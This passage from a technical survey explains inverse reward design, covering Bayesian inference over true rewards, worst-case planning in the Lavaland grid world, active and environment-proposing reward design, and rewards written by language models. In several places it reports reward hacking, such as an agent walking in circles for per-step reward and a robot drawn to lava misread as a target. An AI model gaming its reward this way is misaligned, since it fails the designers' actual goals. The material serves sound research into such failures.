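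The proof has two steps. First, the shift adds w̃·φ₀ to the proxy reward of every trajectory. This leaves the differences between the trajectories' rewards unchanged, so the robot behaves as before and φ̃ becomes φ̃ + φ₀. Second, the numerator exp(β w·φ̃) and every term in Z(w) are each multiplied by exp(β w·φ₀), which cancels. In the maximum-entropy version, each term of the sum over trajectories is multiplied by exp(w·φ₀). Raising the sum to the power β turns this factor into exp(β w·φ₀), which again cancels.

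Suppose both routes in the example begin with three more dirt cells. The routes are worth −7 and −9 under the first two candidates, and −7 and −5 under the third. The gaps are still 2, so the likelihoods are still 0.881 and 0.119.

The shift must add the same total to every trajectory. Adding a fixed amount per cell would add twice as much to route A, which has four cells, as to route B, which has two. With a fixed horizon, every trajectory has the same number of steps, so adding a fixed amount in every state adds the same total to each trajectory.

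So a proxy can reveal only how Alice compares trajectories, not how good each one is in absolute terms. Two candidates that differ by a constant on every training trajectory are equally likely unless their prior probabilities differ. This is a problem when a robot plans cautiously by comparing the values that different candidates assign to the same trajectory.

### Demonstrations and rewards as evidence

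The maximum-entropy approximation shows how close inverse reward design (IRD) is to inverse reinforcement learning. In both, an agent infers a hidden reward by assuming that somebody chose well but not perfectly. In inverse reinforcement learning the agent observes behaviour, whereas in IRD it observes a reward function and has to compute the behaviour itself.

This way, Alice doesn't have to demonstrate anything. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a robot arm with seven joints, whose motors nobody could control directly. In practice, people already give the arm a sequence of small objectives by specifying points for it to pass through and leaving the movement between them to a controller.

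The thesis also argues that a person can give a reward-learning robot an order it cannot make sense of. Suppose the robot can take one of three actions, with features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third action is best if the two reward weights have a positive sum, and the first is best if the sum is negative. The middle action can at most tie with the others. A person may have a good reason for ordering the middle action that the robot's features don't capture, but a robot that infers weights from the order and then optimises them has no reason to prefer that action. Communicating through proxy rewards avoids this problem because the behaviour that optimises a proxy is best for at least one reward, the proxy itself.

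Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard their method as a complement to demonstrations, since some goals are easier to show than to write down.

### What a speaker could have said instead

"Inverse Reward Design" also compares IRD with the way people interpret language. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, although the sentence would still be true if they were. The philosopher Paul Grice explained in 1975 that listeners draw such inferences because they expect a speaker who meant "all" to say so. Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation, and Michael Frank, Noah Goodman and others have since modelled it with Bayes' rule.

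A small version of such a model has two possibilities, equally likely at the outset: all the apples are red, or only some are. A literal listener who hears "all" is certain, and one who hears "some" stays at 1/2. Now take a speaker who knows the truth and picks each word in proportion to the probability that the literal listener will then give to it. If all the apples are red, this speaker says "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third. If only some are red, the speaker always says "some". A listener who understands this and hears "some" puts the probability that all are red at

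(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4.

Alice is like the speaker, the literal agent is like the literal listener, and an agent that uses IRD is like the listener who thinks about why the speaker chose that word. The words the speaker could have used correspond to the proxies in Z(w), and in both cases the choice is informative only when compared with the alternatives.

"Some" suggests "not all" because "all" would have served the speaker better if it were true. Alice's zero on lava doesn't similarly suggest that she is indifferent to lava, because a proxy with −10 on lava would have served her no better in training.

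Alice also differs from the speaker in that she isn't trying to inform anybody. She wants good behaviour in the training environment, and she chooses her proxy for an agent that will take it literally. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell described IRD as a two-turn game in which a person sees the training environment and writes a proxy, and the robot then acts in an environment the person didn't know about. Hadfield-Menell conceded that the model leaves out a potentially large source of information. People often pick training environments because they show what matters, and a robot could learn from that choice too.

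### The choice of prior

The reviewer who queried the normalising constant also asked what to do about the prior, while accepting that no answer would suit every case. The robot's beliefs about lava depend entirely on the prior, because its only data is a single proxy that carries no information about lava. In many Bayesian problems, by contrast, the prior hardly matters once there is enough data. The robot also can't treat every possible lava weight as equally likely, because the weights have no limit and the likelihood is the same for all of them, so the posterior probabilities could never sum to 1.

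A careless prior can make a proxy look informative about a weight when it isn't. In the two-route example, the probability that lava has a weight of −10 rose from 1/3 to 0.468 because the only candidate Alice's choice counted against, (−1, −1, 0), had a lava weight of zero. If the robot also considers (−1, −1, −10), and all four candidates start out equally likely, the posterior is 0.440 for each of the two with −3 on grass and 0.060 for each of the others. The probability that lava has a weight of −10 then stays at 1/2.

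The prior also has to keep the weights to a reasonable size. A candidate of (−10, −30, 0) has the same ratio between dirt and grass as Alice's proxy, but its likelihood is almost 1, compared with 0.881 for (−1, −3, 0). Under this designer model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so the likelihood alone favours ever larger weights.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a Gaussian prior. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell attributed this to "being lazy" and said that a better prior would allow for rare but severe failures. A Gaussian centred on zero makes an unfamiliar terrain as likely to be good as bad. Hadfield-Menell remarked that, for all the robot knows, the lava might be a magic carpet that would carry it straight to the gold.

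The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that making extreme values equally more likely at both ends of the distribution would not be enough, because very good outcomes would become more likely along with disasters. Hadfield-Menell agreed that only the lower tail should be heavier, and thought it might then be easier to leave the prior alone and change what the robot maximises. The 2017 experiments did this by having the robot plan for the worst of the rewards it considered plausible.

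## 2017: the Lavaland experiments and planning under an uncertain reward

Inverse reward design gives the robot a probability for each candidate true reward. To act, the robot also needs a rule for choosing a trajectory when the candidates rank trajectories differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out such a rule in an appendix, and their experiments depend on it as much as on the inference.

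### Why the average is not cautious

The obvious rule is to maximise expected reward. Because the reward is linear in the features, the expected reward of a trajectory is

E[w·φ(ξ)] = E[w]·φ(ξ).

The robot therefore behaves as if it were certain that the true weights were the posterior mean, no matter how widely the candidates spread around it. It treats a terrain that is certainly worth −1 the same as one that is equally likely to be worth +9 or −11.

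Suppose the robot keeps its posterior from the two-route example and moves to a test environment with two new routes. Route C crosses one dirt cell and one lava cell. Route D crosses seven dirt cells.

| Candidate true reward (dirt, grass, lava) | Posterior | Route C | Route D |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3, 0) | 0.468 | −1 | −7 |
| (−1, −3, −10) | 0.468 | −11 | −7 |
| (−1, −1, 0) | 0.063 | −1 | −7 |
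| Posterior mean | | −5.7 | −7 |
| Worst case | | −11 | −7 |

The literal agent compares −1 with −7 and takes route C, through the lava. The planner that uses the posterior mean lowers its estimate for route C to −5.7 but still takes that route. It would switch to route D only if the probability of a −10 weight on lava rose above 0.6. A robot that plans for the worst candidate compares −11 with −7 and takes route D, over the dirt.

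If the three candidates and their probabilities were exactly right, route C would be better on average, so the worst-case rule needs a defence. When Daniel Filan raised this in the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell replied that maximising expected reward would in practice differ little from following the proxy, because the agent would assign the prior mean value to terrain the designer never considered. Risk aversion accounts for the fact that some failures are catastrophic without requiring anyone to specify how likely they are. Hadfield-Menell called this a heuristic and wanted to know what features of the interaction between a person and a robot would make it the right policy. Filan said it resembled infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent plans for the worst of several probability distributions.

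### Two versions of the worst case

The robot can't check every possible reward, so it draws a sample of weight vectors w₁, w₂ and so on from the posterior and plans for the worst of those. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The trajectory-wide rule finds the worst candidate for each complete trajectory and picks the trajectory that does best:

maximise over ξ: minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ).

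The per-time-step rule takes the worst candidate separately in each state s along the way and adds up the results:

maximise over ξ: Σ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(s).

The per-time-step rule is more pessimistic because it can take the worst value at each step from a different candidate. Suppose one candidate gives lava −10 and ice 0, and another gives lava 0 and ice −10. A route over one lava cell and one ice cell is worth −10 under either candidate, so the trajectory-wide rule values it at −10. The per-time-step rule values it at −20, although neither candidate does. If the robot could instead take a detour over 15 dirt cells worth −1 each, it would cross the lava and ice under the trajectory-wide rule and take the detour under the per-time-step rule.

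The per-time-step rule is also easier to compute. It gives each state a fixed worst-case reward, so the robot can use an ordinary planner. Under the trajectory-wide rule, the worst candidate depends on the whole route, so the reward is no longer a sum over states and planning requires a method based on linear programming.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the per-time-step rule was substantially more robust than the trajectory-wide rule, and that this choice mattered more than anything else they varied in the planner. They suspect that sampling explains the difference. The trajectory-wide rule accounts for the worst case on every terrain only if a single sampled candidate contains all of those worst cases, while the per-time-step rule only needs each one to appear somewhere in the sample. If lava and ice each have a 10 percent posterior probability of being disastrous, independently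 of each other, a sample of 20 candidates has an 18 percent chance of including one under which both are disastrous. It has a 77 percent chance of including at least one candidate under which lava is disastrous and at least one under which ice is.

Neither rule has an explicit setting for the robot's caution, but the sample size acts as one. If the posterior for the lava weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, the worst of 10 samples is about −7.7 on average and the worst of 1,000 is about −16.2. A robot that draws more samples will therefore take longer detours to avoid lava, even though its posterior is the same. The rules also ignore how probable each candidate is once it is in the sample.

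### Worst compared with what?

Adding the same vector to the feature counts of every trajectory doesn't change the posterior. It also doesn't change the mean planner's choice, because every trajectory's expected reward changes by the same amount, but it can change the worst-case planner's choice.

Suppose the robot measures features relative to route C, which crosses the lava, by subtracting C's feature counts from those of both routes. Route C is then worth 0 under every candidate. Route D, the detour, is worth −6 under the two candidates for which lava is harmless and +4 under the one that penalises it. D's worst case is now −6, so the cautious robot drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show more generally that, given two actions, if the features of one are all set to zero, the robot will choose it unless the other scores higher under every candidate. The zero point of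 a feature is usually arbitrary, so the resulting caution is usually arbitrary too.

Hadfield-Menell's first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" because of this problem, and the cause took a long time to find. As the AXRP interview explains, the proxy provides no evidence about a constant that a candidate adds to every trajectory. This constant can drift when a sampling method moves from one candidate to the next in random steps. Suppose it has drifted down by 20 for the first candidate in the table, which gives lava a weight of zero. That candidate now values the lava route at −21 and the other route at −27, lower than any other candidate does. It therefore determines the worst case for both routes, and the robot takes the lava route because this candidate does not penalize lava.

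The remedy is to subtract from each candidate's evaluation the value cᵢ that the same candidate gives to some reference:

maximise over ξ: minᵢ [wᵢ·φ(ξ) − cᵢ].

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references. One is the initial state, so that staying put is worth zero under every candidate. Another is φ̃, the feature counts that the proxy produced in training. The last is the set of all trajectories available in the test environment, with

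cᵢ = log Σ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)).

In that case the quantity in brackets is the log probability of the trajectory under the maximum-entropy model, and the robot looks for a route that compares tolerably well with the alternatives whichever candidate is true. The three can disagree, as the trajectory-wide rule shows when applied to routes C and D:

| Reference | Worst case for C | Worst case for D | Choice |
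|---|---|---|---|
| Staying at the start | −11 | −7 | D |
| Route A, from training | −7 | −3 | D |
| All available trajectories | −4.0 | −6.0 | C |

With the last reference, the robot enters the lava because the rule compares possible losses. Route C, through the lava, loses 4 compared with the detour, D, if lava is bad, but D loses 6 compared with C if lava is harmless, so the rule picks C. The robot would take the detour only if some candidate gave lava a weight below about −12.

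The reference also determines what the robot does when nothing looks safe. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 under every candidate, and the reference is staying at the start. Route C is worth −1 at worst and route D is worth +3 at worst, so the robot takes D. If something blocks D, the robot stays where it is. A robot that uses training feature counts as its reference would instead try to reproduce the mixture of terrain it would have crossed in training.

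Training feature counts worked best in the comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attributed this to their training and test maps being similar, so that a trajectory much like the training ones was usually still available. They expected the right choice to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the same options: a worst case per state, a worst case per trajectory, or a comparison with baseline features.

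Hadfield-Menell concluded that uncertainty alone doesn't determine a fallback behavior, so a designer who wants the robot to act differently when it is unsure what to do has to specify how. Filan had asked in the AXRP interview whether a robot that guesses at its designer's meaning would be harder to predict than one that follows instructions literally. Hadfield-Menell answered that the designer builds in predictable behavior through the reference point.

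### Four versions of Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method under four conditions in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. They generated the maps at random, favouring those in which neighbouring cells matched. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava.

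In the side-effects condition, the robot has one feature for each kind of terrain, including lava. Training contains no lava, so this condition is the route example on a larger map.

The reward-hacking condition gives the robot two sensors, each with features for dirt, grass and target. The sensors always agree in training. In the test environment, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target, and the proxy relies on the second. This imitates the boat race, where earning points no longer matched making progress. Suppose a target is worth +1 and grass −0.2. A reward that uses the sensor that reads lava as the target assigns lava +1, and one that uses the other sensor assigns it −0.2. Both fit the training behaviour equally well, as does any mixture of the two whose shares add up to 1. All of these rewards assign +1 to a real target, so a worst-case planner heads for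 a cell that both sensors identify as the target.

In the other two conditions, the terrain type is hidden, and the robot sees 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a Gaussian distribution that differs between terrains. The designer has in mind Alice's values of +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and has forgotten that lava exists. In the raw-observations condition, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used linear regression on 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target to predict the reward from the 50 numbers. In the classifier condition, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and gave each cell the designer's value for its label.

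A robot can avoid lava even if it has no lava feature. Suppose one of the 50 numbers is close to zero on all three familiar terrains and large on lava. The weight on that number hardly affects behaviour in training, so the posterior includes rewards that give it a large negative weight and therefore penalise lava. In practice the difference would be spread over many numbers, but the same reasoning applies.

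### What the robots did

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. They compared a literal agent with two inverse reward design agents, one for each way of approximating the normalising constant. They report the results in bar charts, without exact percentages or the number of runs.

In the side-effects condition the new agents avoided the lava, and in the reward-hacking condition they went less often to the cells that fooled one sensor. The chart's scale stops at 40 percent, so even the literal agent touched lava in fewer than half of the runs. The results with raw observations were essentially the same as in these simpler conditions, which is the most encouraging finding because the robot had not been given lava as a category.

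Every method did much worse with classifier outputs, and the chart for the last two conditions has a scale that runs to 80 percent. The literal agent did worse because the classifier has to give lava one of three wrong labels, and a single lava cell labelled "target" is enough to attract the robot. If a map has five lava cells and each receives one of the three labels at random, the chance that at least one is labelled "target" is 87 percent. Inference was also harder, because the robot was looking for a linear reward on the 50 numbers and a classifier's label is not a linear function of them. The robot had to find a linear reward that explained the training behaviour at all, as well as work out which other rewards would explain it equally well. With raw observations the proxy is already linear, so finding a linear reward that fits is much easier.

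Some features of the experimental design favour the method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their planner by comparing all six combinations of worst-case rule and reference point in the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions, so its success in those two conditions is less impressive. They also drew the proxies for these conditions uniformly at random, so the results provide little evidence about whether designers choose proxies as the inference assumes. And because only 5 percent of the test cells were lava, there was usually a way around it.

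The measure is also narrow, because a robot that never moved would touch no lava and get a perfect score. A robot with a simple rule against entering terrain it had not seen in training would score almost as well, but the experiments did not include one for comparison. They also did not include a robot that used the posterior mean, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the inference and how much from the pessimism.

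Inverse reward design differs from a rule of avoiding anything new. If the training map had contained lava in a walled-off corner, the robot would have seen lava but would still be uncertain about its weight, because no lava weight could have affected the robot's behaviour. Lavaland contains no such case.

The method also differs from approaches to side effects that try to preserve the ability to undo changes. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell pointed out that such an approach avoids lava if entering it has consequences that are hard to undo, but not merely because the designer left lava out of the reward.

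### Gold, scale and human designers

A worst-case planner treats all unfamiliar things alike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava if the designer had not thought of gold. This caution can lose a lot of reward. Suppose the unfamiliar cell on route C might be worth either −10 or +20. The robot takes route D for −7, which is 4 more than it would have got on route C if the cell is bad, but 26 less if the cell is good. Because it avoids the cell, it never finds out which.

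In *Deep Safety*, a report on the 2017 NeurIPS conference, Krakovna (2018) raised the same worry about a robot that avoids anything new, "whether it be lava or gold", and hoped for ways to explore safely. She found the results encouraging but doubted that they would carry over to more complex settings. The robot avoids reward hacking in Lavaland by noticing that two sensors that used to agree no longer do. This is easy with six features, but the relevant disagreement might be much harder to find in a complex environment.

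Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the best use of the posterior to be asking the designer follow-up questions, and later studies tried this. Asking about the unfamiliar cell would settle whether it was lava or gold, and would be far better than permanently avoiding the cell or driving across it.

*Inverse Reward Design* also lists planning as a limit, because the inference requires it and it becomes a bottleneck in anything much larger than a grid. The paper proposes agent models that plan approximately or learn to plan. Another limit it lists is the use of linear rewards, as the example of terrain seen as colour values showed.

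The designer model also assumes that mistakes are independent. In the two-route example, one proxy that leads to route A makes a true reward of (−1, −3, 0) 7.4 times as likely as (−1, −1, 0). Two proxies written separately, both leading to A, would raise the ratio to about 55. That is correct if the designer makes a fresh random error each time. But a designer who consistently misjudges how the robot will respond to grass would make the same mistake twice, and the robot would become more confident without having learned anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors and experiments on people to future work. In Lavaland, they drew some proxies at random and chose the values for the others themselves.

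## 2018 to 2021: getting more evidence from the designer

One proxy shows only which behaviour Alice wants in one training environment. In Lavaland the robot responded to this by being cautious, but it could also ask Alice for more evidence. She could write several proxies, choose between rewards that somebody else has written, or write a proxy for an environment she hadn't thought of. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried all three between 2018 and 2021.

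### A separate reward for each environment

Designers usually try a reward in several environments and adjust it until it works in all of them. This is tedious because a change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. Ratner and colleagues instead let the designer write a separate reward for each environment, which only has to work there. The robot then combines these rewards.

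The combination extends inverse reward design (IRD) directly. If the designer writes each proxy by looking only at the true reward and the environment in question, the likelihoods multiply:

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × … × P(w̃_N | w, M̃_N).

The next example uses the three candidates from the two-route example, with weights for dirt, grass and lava, in two environments. In the first, the robot can cross four dirt cells or two grass cells. Alice writes (−1, −3, 0), and the robot takes the dirt. In the second, the robot can cross one lava cell or six dirt cells. Alice writes (−1, 0, −8), and the robot takes the dirt again. As before, β is 1 and half of the possible proxies lead to each route.

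| Candidate true reward | Likelihood of first proxy | Likelihood of second proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3, 0) | 0.881 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| (−1, −3, −10) | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.997 |
| (−1, −1, 0) | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The robot is now almost certain that Alice minds lava. Her two proxies disagree about both grass and lava, but this does no harm, because the robot considers only the behaviour that each proxy produces in the environment Alice wrote it for. Averaging the weights would be a mistake, because the average, (−1, −1.5, −4), would send the robot over the grass in the first environment and over the lava in the second.

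Ratner and colleagues tested the method on 30 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The participants used sliders to set the weights for five grid worlds, none of which contained every type of terrain. To measure regret, the researchers fixed a true reward and hid it from the participants. They showed the participants the best path under that reward and asked for weights that would produce that path. Each participant designed rewards both one world at a time and for all five worlds at once.

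The separate rewards took less time to write and led to significantly lower regret on 100 new, randomly generated worlds. The average rating for speed and ease of use was 5.49 for separate design and 2.35 for joint design. Everyone did the separate design first, so any benefit from practice would have favored joint design.

To check whether the improvement came from the Bayesian inference rather than from dividing up the work, Ratner and colleagues also had the robot treat the joint reward as evidence, as in ordinary IRD. This lowered the regret of the joint reward, but the separate rewards still did better. The robot maximised expected reward, so the inference can help even without the worst-case planning used in Lavaland.

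In another study, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to move around a table, a vase and a person. The weights applied to the arm's distance from the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. This time the order of the two methods varied, and the results were similar. On average across the two studies, separate design took 51.4 percent less time and led to 69.8 percent less regret.

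The advantage depended on the environments. Ratner and colleagues ran three further grid-world experiments, each with 80 new participants, in which separate design reduced time by an average of 25.7 percent and regret by 43.6 percent, less than before. One experiment varied how many of the five terrain types appeared in each world. Separate design was better with three or four types, but the two methods performed about equally with two or five. With only two types, the designer has little to balance, and with all five, the designer has to weigh every type against the others in each world, as in joint design.

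In another experiment, separate design kept its advantage in regret and ease with three, five, seven and nine worlds, but it saved a significant amount of time only with five. Each added world makes joint design harder, but it also means writing another reward in separate design.

The remaining experiment varied how many different rewards would produce the desired path. If many do, the designer quickly finds one, but the robot learns little because it can't tell which of them is the true reward. Regret was lowest in environments where few rewards worked, and in those environments separate design no longer gave significantly lower regret.

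Separate design requires the designer to do several small tasks instead of one large one. A real designer would also have to decide which path is best, whereas the researchers showed participants the best path. Designers can also still forget things when they use this method. The robot in the example learned about lava only because Alice had included some in her second environment.

### Choosing between two bad rewards

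Mindermann and colleagues proposed active inverse reward design, in which the designer compares suboptimal behaviours. Writing more proxies for the same environment would give the robot little new information, because the designer would aim for the same best behaviour each time. The paper illustrates the method with a program that buys plane tickets.

Alice wants cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She starts with a reward of −1 per dollar, and the program picks a $6 flight when she would rather have a $7 flight without stops. She adds −5 per stop, the program picks the $7 flight, and she thinks she has finished. She has forgotten about overnight flights, because the program never picked one when it shouldn't have. The following set of flights would fit this story:

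| Price | Stops | Overnight | Alice's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | yes | −6 − 5 − 3 = −14 |
| $7 | 0 | yes | −7 − 3 = −10 |
| $8 | 1 | no | −8 − 5 = −13 |

The $7 flight is the best of the three as long as Alice's penalty for flying overnight is less than $6. That limit is all ordinary IRD can learn about the penalty from her choice, even if it already knows her other weights. If the program later has to choose between two nonstop flights, one overnight for $6 and one in the daytime for $8, the right choice depends on whether the penalty is more than $2. Alice's proxy has no penalty for flying overnight, so a literal agent buys the overnight flight.

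Active IRD would have asked Alice to choose between two rewards for the original three flights. One penalises only the price and leads to the $6 flight. The other penalises only overnight travel and leads to the $8 flight. Neither leads to the $7 flight she likes best, so her answer shows which of the other two she prefers. The $8 flight is worth −13 to her and the $6 flight −14, so she chooses the reward that penalises overnight travel. If she doesn't make mistakes, her penalty must be more than $2, and the program can make the later choice correctly.

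In general, if Alice picks the best of n proxies, there are n possible outcomes. If she compares them two at a time, she can eventually reveal a complete ranking, and there are up to n! of those (n factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). Ten proxies have up to 3,628,800 rankings, though some are impossible because no candidate reward would produce them. Each comparison has only two outcomes, so distinguishing all 3,628,800 could take 22 comparisons or more.

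Since Alice's time is limited, the program chooses the query with the highest expected information gain, which is

H(answer) − E[H(answer | r*)].

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for the toss of a fair coin. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what Alice will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew her true reward, because she sometimes makes mistakes. If both rewards in a query led to the same flight, Alice would choose at random. Both terms would then be one bit, so the query would provide no information.

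Suppose the program assigns equal probability to Alice's overnight penalty being $1 or $3. If she never makes mistakes, her answer to the query about the $6 and $8 flights provides one full bit of information. But the flights differ in value by only 1 in either case, so with a β of 1 she picks the better one 73 percent of the time. The expected gain is only 0.16 bits, and the program would need several such answers to be confident about the penalty.

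A query can have more than two options, but searching every possible query soon becomes impractical, since there are about 75 million ways to choose five rewards from a pool of 100. Mindermann and colleagues instead built each query one reward at a time, each time adding the reward that most increased the expected gain. This takes around 500 evaluations and worked as well as picking the best of 10,000 random queries. The program does all its planning beforehand, so the designer doesn't have to wait.

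They tested the method on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a ten-by-ten grid where the robot should approach "hot" objects and avoid "cold" ones. The program issued up to 20 queries about a single training environment. It then planned with the posterior mean in 100 test environments, and they measured its regret.

They first chose the queries at random to isolate the effect of query size. For comparison, they repeated ordinary IRD 20 times, each time having the designer pick from all 10,000 available proxies. Ordinary IRD did better at the start, because picking the best of 10,000 proxies reveals a lot about what the designer wants. But repeating the same question added little, and smaller queries overtook ordinary IRD within about five questions. Choosing the queries for their expected information gain lowered regret further.

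A simulated designer gave these answers, and its mistakes followed the same error model used for inference, with β set to 0.5 in both. That is the most favourable case for the method. Mindermann and colleagues also assumed that the designer answers large queries as accurately as small ones, which they admitted was unrealistic.

Active IRD spares the designer from writing a reward, but comparing rewards may be harder, because two rewards that differ in many weights may each lead to better behaviour in some respects and worse in others. Mindermann and colleagues therefore tried queries in which the program fixes most of the weights and the designer sets only one, two or three. This worked well even with a single adjustable weight. It also worked when the true reward depended on products of features as well as on the features themselves, even though the designer could only write linear proxies,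 as long as the program allowed for such a reward. When the program considered only linear rewards, it ended up with little uncertainty but high regret.

An experiment suggests that people could find the comparisons hard. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for a version of Singh, Lewis and Barto's grid with food and water. Participants could consult an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with videos. A choice counted as right if agents trained on the chosen reward performed better.

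When they saw only the two reward functions, they chose correctly 65 percent of the time on average, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. Their success rate rose to 93 percent when they also saw a score for how closely each reward agreed with the expert's ranking. These results support Mindermann and colleagues' precaution of making sure the designer could answer every query by looking at the behaviour each reward would produce. The score is less useful to Alice, because somebody has to rank the trajectories first.

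Language models make it possible to ask such questions in words. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that uses a language model to propose questions, then picks the one with the highest expected information gain. This method improved the assistant's chance of finding the product the customer wanted.

If a feature is missing from the training environment, as with lava, the program can't learn its weight from any query. Mindermann and colleagues therefore suggested that the program should choose the environment as well as the queries.

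### Letting the robot choose the environment

Engineers who build a self-driving car test its reward in a few traffic situations, find a new one in which the car behaves badly, and revise the reward. This process may continue after the car is on sale. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) proposes that the robot look for such situations itself. The robot uses the current proxy to infer what the true reward might be, then suggests an environment for the designer to consider next. The designer either writes a proxy for that environment alone, as in Ratner and colleagues' method, or revises a single proxy to work in all the environments so far.

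The robot picks the environment that it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the true reward the most:

H(w | evidence so far) − E[H(w | evidence so far and the next proxy)].

This is the same kind of information gain that Mindermann and colleagues used. He and Dragan calculated it from uncertainty about the reward instead of uncertainty about the designer's answer, but both calculations give the same number.

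To calculate the expectation exactly, the robot would have to take each candidate true reward, simulate the many proxies that a fallible designer might write for it, and update its beliefs after each one. He and Dragan simplified this by assuming that the next proxy would be the true reward itself, so each candidate requires only one update. The robot also looks only one proposal ahead.

Suppose Rob has narrowed Alice's true reward down to (−1, −3, 0) and (−1, −3, −10), which are equally likely and differ only on lava. An environment without lava would not help him tell them apart. He could instead propose one with two routes, one over a dirt cell and a lava cell and the other over seven dirt cells. If lava is harmless, Alice's next proxy should send him over the lava, and otherwise it should send him over the dirt. With a β of 1 and half of the proxies leading to each route, the expected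 information gain is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1. Allowing for mistakes in Alice's next proxy gives the same figure to two decimal places.

The example also shows why the current proxy tends to fail in informative environments. The robot can learn something only if the remaining candidates would lead to different behaviour, and then its best guess has a fair chance of being wrong. The robot found failures even though He and Dragan didn't program it to look for them.

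They tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost of three lanes, past two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six weights, including ones for speed, staying in lane and keeping away from other cars. They compared the environments the robot proposed with random ones and with the "most difficult" ones, in which the cars and cones were closest. With simulated designers, the robot's environments led to lower regret than either alternative, whether the designer wrote a separate proxy each time or revised a joint one.

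The inference assumed a β of 1, but the simulated designers were much less reliable, with a β of 0.1 divided by the number of environments they were considering. The method therefore tolerated at least this error in the designer model. Some of the useful environments looked easy. In one, there were only two other cars on the road, but the current reward made the car crash.

He and Dragan then recruited 14 robotics experts from their university. The experts designed rewards for their own idea of good driving, so this time there was no known true reward. The researchers instead counted violations of seven rules, such as those against colliding, leaving the road or accelerating too sharply. After four rounds of design, the rewards written with the robot's proposals led to the fewest violations in new environments.

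The experts also watched how the car would drive in each proposed environment under their current reward, and rated its behaviour. By their ratings, the robot's proposals exposed more bad driving than the "difficult" environments did. In some of the cases they rated worst, the car broke none of the seven rules but only narrowly avoided a collision. He and Dragan describe searching for rule violations as common practice in industry, and such a search would have missed these cases.

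The designer has to write or revise a reward in every round, and in this study also had to wait for the next proposal. The robot had to solve 32,000 planning problems to compare 64 possible environments using 500 candidate rewards. This took four minutes on a cloud computer because it could solve hundreds of problems at once, and would otherwise have taken about three and a half hours.

The robot sampled those 64 environments at random, and He and Dragan suggested searching more cleverly. *CRED* (2026) searches with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next. People then compare two trajectories in the chosen environment, which is easier than writing a reward.

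The method requires a simulator or a large collection of environments, and the robot can propose only environments from that source. If a simulator has no lava, the robot will never propose an environment that reminds Alice of lava. The method helps designers who could recognise a problem if they saw it, but only if the source includes that problem.

### Rewards written by language models

Designers can now also describe a task in words and let a language model write the reward function. These rewards are often unreliable. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* introduced a system that generates and tests many candidates, because its experiments showed the average candidate fails. Several recent systems treat such rewards as guesses to be tested, but most address a different problem from IRD.

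In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to write rewards for small grid worlds. In one, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal succeeded 2.3 percent of the time. With rewards the model wrote in a single attempt, the average was 58.3 percent, but results ranged from almost no success to near-perfect success. One reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, much like Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated cyclist.

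Wang and colleagues then trained an agent briefly on each reward, looked for signs of trouble, and asked the model for a revision. For example, a high reward with a low success rate suggested that the agent was collecting reward without doing the task. After up to three revisions, average success rose to 97.6 percent. Much of the improvement seems to have come from telling the model about common mistakes. When the researchers gave the same general advice for the first attempt as for the revisions, revising showed no statistically significant benefit in any of six comparisons, which covered three models on two tasks.

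Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call such rewards "reward hypotheses" in *RHYVE*. Their method copies a partly trained agent once for each candidate reward, trains each copy briefly with its reward, and compares how well the copies then perform the task. The copies start with the same abilities, so differences between them should mostly reflect the rewards.

The comparison was unreliable early in training. Wu and colleagues repeated the test at four points in training on a simulated robot arm task, training each copy for 400 updates. Only half of the repetitions agreed on which reward was best at the earliest point, but all of them agreed at the three later points. An unskilled agent may never reach the situations in which the rewards differ. The method identified the best reward every time with three or five candidates, but only half the time with ten.

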